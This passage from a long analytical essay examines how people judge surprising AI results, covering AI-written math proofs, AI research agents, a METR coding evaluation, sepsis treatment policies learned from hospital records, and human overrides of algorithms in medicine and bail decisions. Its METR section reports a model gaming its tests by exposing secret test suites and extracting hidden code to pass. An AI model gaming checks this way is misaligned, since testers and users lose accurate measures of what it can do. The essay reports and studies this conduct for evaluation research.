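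Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures affect how far to trust the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Suppose the model really solved 340 of the 4,000 problems and, for 1% of the other 3,660, wrote a wrong proof that passed the company's review. About 37 of the 377 published results would be wrong, or nearly one in ten. The failures don't affect trust in results with Lean proofs, since a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts went wrong.

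A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026 with a Lean proof for each result, presented problems on which the company said there had been no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that experts who read it found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

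An earlier claim was refuted more quickly. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the man who runs the website listing the problems replied at once that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained solutions. Even if every proof in them was correct, the announcement was wrong, and only someone who knew how the list worked could see that.

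### Research with no checker

Much research has no exact statement to check, so judging it depends even more on such knowledge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could review the results.

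One question was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be separated and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for tables of data starts to lose accuracy on new data, without access to the right answers. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6.

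In the alarm project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model. None worked, and the agent concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, knew from experience that those signals don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". A few failed experiments, unlike a mathematical proof, can't show that something doesn't exist.

The agent's paper recommended a different alarm to replace the ones that failed. Nguyen noticed that the main text and the appendix described it differently. One description exactly matched a method that other researchers had already published, and the other matched part of a second published method. A reader who didn't know those two papers could have taken the alarm for a new idea. It also did worse on real changes to the data than on artificial ones, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.76 on a scale where 0.5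 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found a problem with how the agent measured success. It had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. Those counts may show little about a model's personality, since the training itself taught the model to use such words. The agent had also failed to make the models behave harmfully. Africa knew that such behaviour is hard to bring out at all, and he put the failure down largely to the agent's small training sets. Someone new to the field could have taken the failure as reassuring evidence about the models.

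Knowing the field also helped Africa recognize good results. One experiment produced a model that adopted the style of a badly behaved model without giving very harmful answers or taking harmful actions. Africa considered this a significant finding because it went against expectations and no public paper seemed to have reported it.

The original authors are not neutral judges. They knew an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the questions their own way, so they might have rejected a good approach because it was unfamiliar, much as grandmasters rejected some of AlphaZero's moves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. But several of the objections don't depend on taste, since anyone can compare the two descriptions of the alarm or see the score fall on real data.

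AI reviewing tools raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own review step never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. Both papers deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether the step can tell good papers from bad or would reject any paper.

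Ordinary peer review is also unreliable. In two experiments, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances, so one acceptance is weak evidence that a system does good research.

Two papers are too few to show how well AI agents do research in general. A rerun of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar faults, which makes it less likely that the faults came from one particular model or set of tools.

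### An ingenious solution or a loophole

Long programming tasks seem easier to judge, because a computer can score them automatically. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people a few minutes to a day.

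In some runs the model got a passing score by breaking the rules. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depends on how those runs count:

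| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The way testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of 12 hours each, solving eight honestly, failing six and cheating on six. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester drops those runs and 70% if they count as successes. Its time horizon is therefore below 12 hours by the first count and above it by the other two.

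Counting the cheating runs as failures measures what the model does within the rules, which may be less than it could do if it tried. Counting them as successes measures how often it can get a passing score by any means. Leaving them out would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly, and then the score would overstate its ability. In METR's data, leaving them out also removed all the results for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

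METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. Even the lowest figure may be too high, because any cheating the testers missed counts as a success.

Finding a secret test suite takes skill, and the score doesn't distinguish it from an unexpected but honest solution. DeepMind researchers discussed this problem in a 2020 essay on specification gaming, their name for behaviour that meets the literal terms of a goal without achieving what its designers intended. Whether a solution counts as gaming depends on what people wanted, not on how clever it is. For example, an attacker won some games because KataGo passed too early. Those wins were valid under the scoring rules, but the researchers testing KataGo blocked them to look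 for a deeper weakness.

One way to tell a new method from a loophole is to change the test but keep the task. Suppose two programs must sort lists of numbers, and both pass 100 tests. The first uses a new sorting method, while the second copies the expected answers from a file it found. Given 100 new lists and no answer file, the first still passes and the second fails. This won't expose every loophole, since some work on any version of the test.

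### What makes early judgement possible

Three features help people judge a surprising result before they see its effects: a precise goal, a cheap check and a visible method.

| Result | Precise goal | Cheap check | Visible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Yes, once people confirm the statement | Yes | Not needed |
| Manuscript without a Lean proof | Yes | No | Yes, but hard to follow |
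| Agent's research paper | No | No | Yes, in the text, code and logs |
| Scored programming task | Only partly | Yes, but open to exploits | Only if testers can inspect the run |

People can rely on an easy check without seeing a system's method only if the check covers the whole goal. A Lean proof that a program sorts correctly would cover every possible list, while a set of tests covers only the lists in it. Even without cheating, a program that fails on one list in 1,000 passes 100 random tests about 90% of the time. Testers who rely on scores therefore need to see how the system got them. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited written reasoning. METR approved of the company's decision not to train the model against that reasoning, because such training could teach the model to hide what it was doing.

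When the goal is vague and there is no easy way to check a result, reviewers who can see the method can reject the result early more easily than they can approve it. Nguyen had to find only one unsupported leap to reject the agent's main conclusion. To approve it, a reviewer would have had to check the data, the code and the earlier literature, and then decide whether the answer mattered. Neither agent produced a good paper, so nobody has yet tested whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one that looked strange.

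## Treatment advice in medicine

A doctor who receives surprising treatment advice has no proof to check and often little time to decide. The patient's outcome may not be known for weeks, and even then nobody can see what another treatment would have done. Sepsis is a good example because doctors disagree about how to treat it and researchers have built a system that advises on it.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors try to maintain the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill the patient. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that over 40% of patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, die in hospital, and that the right balance between the two treatments is still disputed. These decisions matter a great deal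 on average, but *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls their influence on individual outcomes "largely unknowable".

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a system that learned from hospital records to recommend doses. The researchers used 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital, keeping a fifth for validation, then tested the system on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units elsewhere in the United States.

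The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and recorded 48 variables for each block, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar readings, which served as the patient's possible states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses, and the lowest dose of each was zero. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days later and −100 if not.

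For each state and action, the researchers counted how often patients had moved to each of the other states. They then calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected reward. The resulting list of 750 recommendations is called a policy.

On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In the second set of hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

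Komorowski and colleagues had two main pieces of evidence that the policy was better than the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the policy recommended. They also estimated the policy's value at 84.5 on the reward scale, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

If a share m of patients dies, the average reward is 100 − 200 × m, so a value of 84.5 corresponds to mortality of about 8%. The researchers also discounted later rewards slightly, so the implied mortality is even lower. In those hospitals, 16.4% of the patients had died, so the estimate implied that better doses of two familiar treatments would cut deaths by more than half. That would be extraordinary in a field where, according to the same paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new treatments had failed.

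Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that its AI system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. But the system had never treated anyone, so every comparison relied on estimates from old records of how patients would have fared under its advice.

### Valuing a policy that nobody has tried

The usual method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to past patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, so that these patients represent everyone else. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the calculation.

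Let b(a|s) be the probability that doctors choose action a in state s, and let e(a|s) be the probability that the new policy chooses it. For each decision in a patient's stay, divide e by b for the treatment the patient actually received. Multiplying these ratios gives the patient's weight:

w = [e(a₁|s₁) ÷ b(a₁|s₁)] × [e(a₂|s₂) ÷ b(a₂|s₂)] × …

The estimated value of the policy is then the weighted average of the outcomes R over all N patients:

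value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) ÷ N

Suppose 1,000 patients each face three decisions, and doctors choose the new policy's treatment 20% of the time at each one. About 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8 patients will have received the policy's treatment all three times. Each of them has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.008 = 125, and the other 992 have a weight of zero. If seven of the eight survive, the estimated value is 75. If six survive, it is 50. One patient therefore changes the estimate by 25 points, nearly as much as the reported gap between the AI Clinician and the doctors.

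Real stays involve more decisions, so matches are rarer. Even if doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time, only about 5% of patients would match it through all 13 decisions of an average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data.

The number of matching patients also varies by chance. If 16 patients in the example had matched instead of eight, and all had survived, the estimate would have been 200, although no policy can score above 100. Gottesman and colleagues found that such estimates fell outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N, as Komorowski and colleagues did, keeps the estimate within range but introduces some bias.

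They also made the policy slightly random for the evaluation, so it chose its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the others. This gives every patient some weight, but usually very little. If doctors were equally likely to choose the preferred action or a particular alternative, a patient whose treatment differed from the policy's preference just once would count about 1/2,400 as much as one whose treatment always matched it.

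A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted patients would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

If one patient has weight 100 and the other 99 each have weight 1, the effective sample size is 199² ÷ 10,099, or about 3.9. The estimate is about as reliable as one based on four equally weighted patients, even though the records contain 100.

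Gottesman and colleagues trained their own sepsis policy on data from the same Boston hospital. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 had any weight. These patients had atypically short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action had only 167 usable patients.

More records don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), an evaluation of stroke treatment policies, one estimate drew on 44,894 patients but had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the total. The study cites 10% as a commonly recommended minimum. Some methods add a model's predictions to stabilize the estimate, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that these methods also depend on the effective sample size.

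The more a policy departs from what doctors do, the fewer past patients can show whether it works. If no doctor has tried a treatment on patients in a given state, there are no matching patients, so reweighting can't distinguish a brilliant recommendation from a blunder.

### When sicker patients get more treatment

Even a large effective sample can mislead if the records leave out something that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so a calculation that doesn't fully account for how sick they were will make treatment look harmful.

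Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a sign of this problem in the original results. In most of Komorowski and colleagues' 500 models, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. The policy scores well because the only patients who match it are those who never needed treatment, and nobody believes it would save lives if applied to every sepsis patient.

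The finding that mortality was lowest where doses matched has a similar weakness. Suppose 100 mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor and 5 die, while 100 severely ill patients receive a large dose and 40 die. A policy of never giving vasopressors matches the treatment of the mildly ill patients. Mortality is therefore 5% where treatment matched the policy and 40% where it didn't, even though the policy would be disastrous for the severely ill patients.

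Gottesman and colleagues tested this on their data by plotting mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. Their learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone all produced the U-shaped curve expected of a good policy, with the lowest mortality at zero. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses the sickest patients received, so all three curves mainly showed that patients on large doses died more often.

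### Advice based on six patients

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for its most surprising recommendations. They then read the medical notes of patients the recommendations would have applied to.

One was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors, and later gave her drugs to remove excess fluid. She went home on the fifth day in good condition. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave about 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the line open, and no vasopressor. The rebuilt system recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial vasopressor dose, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs.

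Ji and colleagues traced the recommendation to the training data. Only six patients in that state had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who had received the common treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. The system compared 100% survival with 92% and recommended the rarer treatment, without accounting for the size of the groups. But if both treatments had a true survival rate of 92%, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time.

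Other states showed the same pattern. In the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the action the system recommended, the recommendation was based on an average of 6.4 observations. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the system recommended one in 87, including a large dose in 49. The 100 states accounted for about a quarter of the training data.

The simulated patients also differed from real ones in their use of vasopressors, which doctors normally wean patients off before they leave intensive care. Of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 53% ended with the patient still on these drugs, compared with 5% of the real ones. The four-hour blocks may partly explain this. If a patient's blood pressure drops and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one block, the record can show a stable patient on vasopressors.

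Another patient had advanced lung cancer. In every simulated continuation, he was alive after 90 days on limited fluids and vasopressors, neither of which treats the tumour. In reality, he, his family and his doctors eventually chose comfort over further aggressive treatment. The system's only goal was survival, so it couldn't have represented that choice.

Ji and colleagues knew how these patients had fared when they read the notes, and knowing the outcome can distort a reviewer's judgement, as it did among anaesthetists. They also chose extreme cases, so the two patients don't show how often the system errs. But the count of six patients doesn't depend on hindsight, because anyone could have found it before the woman's treatment without knowing the right dose.

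Gottesman and colleagues saw the opposite kind of odd advice in their own experiments, where learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the records contained almost no untreated patients who were that sick, the algorithm had little evidence against withholding treatment.

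Gottesman and colleagues also checked consistency by rerunning the clustering four times with different random starting points, using a simpler version with 100 states. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Some of the conflicting treatments may be about equally good, but a doctor who sees only one recommendation would not know that another run might have advised something else. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that another sepsis system was similarly sensitive to its inputs, time steps, reward and random seed.

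### The developers' reply

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in detail to Jeter and colleagues in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They stressed that the system was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and that it needed testing in clinical trials.

They agreed that the no-treatment policy scored well because its score counted only the healthiest patients, but argued that this couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score, since the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. That is a fair answer to the claim that the AI Clinician in effect recommends no treatment. But it doesn't show that patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's advice throughout were typical, and the short stays in Gottesman and colleagues' data give reason to doubt that they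 were.

They also said they had limited the system to actions doctors took relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237, almost a third, 5% or fewer had. The system discarded only patterns seen fewer than five times, so a recommendation based on six patients could pass.

Jeter and colleagues published one patient's chart in which their version of the system advised no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who all received both treatments, and that one selected patient proves little. They also noted that the patient's own doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose, perhaps for reasons missing from the chart. The example is therefore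 weak evidence against the original AI Clinician.

The two groups also disagreed about what the system should be rewarded for. Jeter and colleagues wanted it rewarded for keeping blood pressure up, since the drugs do that within minutes. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had rewarded only survival because treatments can improve such readings and still worsen survival, and because randomized trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. Their argument is a good reason not to reject advice just because it ignores a low reading. But they also supported the system's strategy by citing a trial in which early vasopressors improved control of shock, and control of shock is itself a short-term measure of the kind they had warned about.

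Komorowski and colleagues argued that algorithms may suggest new or rarely used treatments. Gottesman and colleagues were more cautious, writing that "AI is not magic" and that a system can't discover an excellent treatment from old records if nobody has tried it. They recommended using such systems to find the best of the decisions doctors already make. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Leo Celi and Aldo Faisal, co-wrote the paper with Gottesman, so the developers and their critics disagreed less than the exchange with Jeter and colleagues suggests.

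Later safety research focused on hazards, a narrower problem than finding the best dose. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and assessed the AI Clinician as part of a safety case. Doctors can often agree that a dose is dangerous even when they disagree about the ideal one. Checking for hazards can stop a gross blunder, but it can't show whether an unusual dose within the accepted range is better than the ordinary one.

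### Testing doctors with unsafe advice

If dangerous advice gets past such checks, the doctor at the bedside has to stop it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse.

Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation on a screen. The researchers had written all the recommendations but told the doctors that they came from an AI tool that had done well on past records. Four recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because they called for extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The researchers then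 asked each doctor whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% when it includes requests for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to a rejection. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). The nurse followed a script to try to change some doctors' minds and succeeded only 5% of the time.

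The doctors' value as a safety net depends on how often the advice is unsafe. On these figures, a doctor's decision to stop a recommendation multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 83 ÷ 29, or about 2.9. In the experiment a third of the recommendations were unsafe, so about 59% of the stopped ones were. If only one in 100 were unsafe, about 3% of the stopped ones would be, and doctors would stop roughly 35 safe recommendations for each unsafe one. Stopping them may still be worthwhile if the unsafe advice could kill and the doctor's own dose is nearly as good as the safe advice.

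The experiment probably overstates how well doctors detect bad advice because the unsafe doses were so extreme, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper. The experiment also included no recommendation that looked dangerous but was right, so a doctor could have done very well by rejecting every extreme dose. The results therefore show that doctors can often catch an obvious blunder, but not that they can recognise a brilliant recommendation.

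### Whether explanations helped

The screen also showed four explanations with each recommendation. One described how much better the AI rated the recommended dose than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in short-term mortality. The other two listed the five most important pieces of patient data and the three most influential past cases. In principle, a doctor could use these to find out why a strange recommendation was wrong.

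Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. On average, they fixed their gaze on the AI screen 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. They fixed their gaze on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few doctors. Festor and colleagues add that doctors didn't look back more at the monitor or the patient's chart after unsafe advice. The doctors seem to have rejected the advice because the dose looked wrong, not because they had investigated further.

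The doctors still rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings didn't correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations. A hospital that asked its doctors whether explanations helped could therefore get a misleading answer. Every doctor saw all four explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations changed any decisions. That would require a comparison group that saw the same advice without explanations.

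### Weak advice in complex cases

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested doctors on harder judgements. They first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its advice was better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases, where a doctor is most likely to want help. An average over all patients would hide this weakness.

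They then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with one of three types of advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. Always following the recommendations would have produced the optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw a less prescriptive type of advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, chose the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time.

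The physicians often improved on poor recommendations instead of just accepting or rejecting them. A doctor can, for example, take the suggestion to start a vasopressor but choose a lower dose, whereas a judge comparing moves chooses between the program's move X and their own move Y.

"Optimal" here means the option that experts rated highest on a grid of possible doses. If the system had recommended a better option that the experts had underrated, following it would have counted as an error. So the study measures how well physicians correct advice that other experts consider weak. It can't measure how many good but surprising recommendations they would override, because only the outcomes of real patients could show that.

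### What a randomized trial can settle

A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to treatment with or without the system's advice and compares how many survive. Chance makes the two groups similar on average, including in ways that no record shows. A trial therefore avoids the main weakness of reweighting, and it uses every patient's outcome. Good results on old records cannot replace a trial. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

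A smaller benefit takes a larger trial to detect. If the AI Clinician cut mortality from 16.4% to 8%, a trial with about 230 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a more plausible fall from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 in each group. Doctors would also override some of the advice, and if that halved the benefit, the trial would need about four times as many patients.

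A trial measures a system's advice together with the doctors' response to it. A good policy may show no benefit because doctors reject its unusual recommendations, and a flawed one may look safe because they catch its worst mistakes. Neither result would show what happens if the hospital later lets the system set doses by itself. Retraining the system could also change much of its advice, as Gottesman and colleagues' repeated runs suggest, so the trial's results might not apply to the new version.

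Even a clear trial result doesn't show which individual decisions helped or harmed. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die under usual care and 15 of 100 die with the system. The system may have saved five patients and harmed none. It may also have saved 15 who would otherwise have died and killed 10 who would have lived. Both possibilities give the same totals, and each patient receives only one of the two treatments, so the trial can't show which occurred. If a patient dies after an unusual dose, the doctor won't know whether the ordinary dose would have saved them.

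A successful trial can also hide dangerous advice that affects only a few patients. Suppose the system gives such advice in a state that affects one patient in 200, raising their mortality from 10% to 30%. Among 6,000 patients, about 30 would be in that state, and the advice would cause about six extra deaths. The whole group would have more than 1,000 deaths, so nobody would notice six more unless they had decided in advance to examine that state.

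Researchers could study surprising advice more directly by randomizing only the disputed decisions. Whenever the system and the doctor disagreed by more than a set amount, and both doses were within accepted limits, they would choose between the two doses at random. With enough disagreements of the same kind, such as early vasopressors for patients with nearly normal blood pressure, the trial could show whether the system's or the doctors' doses were better on average, which would help doctors in later cases of that kind. Randomizing would be unethical where the doctor had good reason to think the advice dangerous, so the most shocking recommendations would remain untested.

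## Oversight where a wrong decision does harm

A trial can show whether a system helps on average, but a hospital or court using it still needs a rule for cases where a person disagrees with it. The usual rule lets the person override the system. Courts and employers have used simple scoring tools this way for years, so researchers have been able to measure how the overrides turned out.

### Judges who depart from the risk score

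In an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm there adds up points for facts such as earlier convictions and pending charges, converts the totals to risk scores from 1 to 6, and recommends release or detention. It is far simpler than a Go engine. The judges could see every factor it used, and they also saw facts it did not use, such as signs of mental illness.

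The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Counting how many released defendants then misbehaved wouldn't show whether those overrides were wise, because a lenient judge releases riskier people on purpose. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among defendants the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

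For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the comparison group is the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than overriding it at random would have. For most of these judges, an objection carried almost no information, although the override rule in the theory section assumes that it carries some.

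The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

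Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify them, because the figures for individual judges were too imprecise. This would make it hard to let only the better judges override.

### The outcomes nobody sees

All these figures depend on a correction for missing outcomes. A defendant in jail can't skip a court date or commit a crime outside, so the records don't show how the people a judge detained would have behaved if the algorithm had released them.

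Suppose the algorithm would release 100 defendants. Judges released 80 of them, and 12 of those misbehaved. If the 20 whom judges detained would all have behaved well, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 12%. If they would all have misbehaved, it would be 32%. A judge with a rate of 18% could be much better than the algorithm or clearly worse. Angelova and colleagues applied these two extreme assumptions to their data and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

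They narrowed the range by using the court's almost random assignment of cases, which meant that different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, within a group with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. A straight line through these points reaches 16% at full release, which estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group. Several ways of drawing the line gave similar results, but extending it to full release is still an extrapolation. The 90% figure also assumes that the judges' only aim was to prevent misconduct, as the law there required.

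Employers have a similar problem, since a firm never learns how a rejected applicant would have worked out. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average, measured mainly by how long workers stayed. Data on output per hour from some of the firms made it unlikely that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for better work.

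This comparison doesn't require guessing how each rejected applicant would have performed. But it leaves open whether a particular exception was sound, because a manager who makes many bad exceptions may also make a few excellent ones.

Other overrides have turned out better. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment where a technical fault sometimes gave call workers the wrong risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong. They had other information about the family, so they could suspect an error when the score clashed with it.

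*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that parolees reoffended less when officers overrode an algorithm to supervise them more closely. This is good evidence that closer supervision reduces reoffending, but weaker evidence that the officers could tell who needed it, since closer supervision might have done the same for other parolees.

### When a person and a system decide together

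*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
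| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The last row is the closest to supervising a superhuman system. In one of the pooled experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were right 55% of the time. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system.

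Showing people an explanation or the system's confidence made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the results offer little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

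### The case for a veto

These studies measure average performance, and a veto may be worth having for a few cases that hardly affect the average. Suppose human review makes a system's decisions worse by 0.1 units each, or 10,000 units over 100,000 decisions. If one of those decisions would do 50,000 units of harm, the review prevents at least as much harm as it causes, on average, as long as the reviewers have at least a one in five chance of stopping that decision.

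A field study could easily miss this benefit. If a system makes a disastrous recommendation once in 100,000 cases, a record as large as the bail study's has a 68% chance of containing none. The study would then count all the harm the overrides did without showing their benefit in preventing disastrous decisions.

But the reviewers still need that one in five chance. Intensive-care doctors stopped most of the extreme doses in the simulated ward because such doses look dangerous to any doctor. They would miss a disastrous decision that looked ordinary. Fear of rare disasters can also make judgement worse, as it seems to have done for the bail judges who jailed low-risk defendants after hearing about another person's crime. The cautious choice also does harm when it means jailing someone or withholding treatment.

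A reviewer's incentives also matter. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it. A reviewer who expects less blame for following the system is a less independent check on it than their power to overrule it suggests.

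The argument for a veto is strongest when people can recognise the danger without following the system's reasoning, and weakest when they can see only that the decision is strange.

### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

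- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
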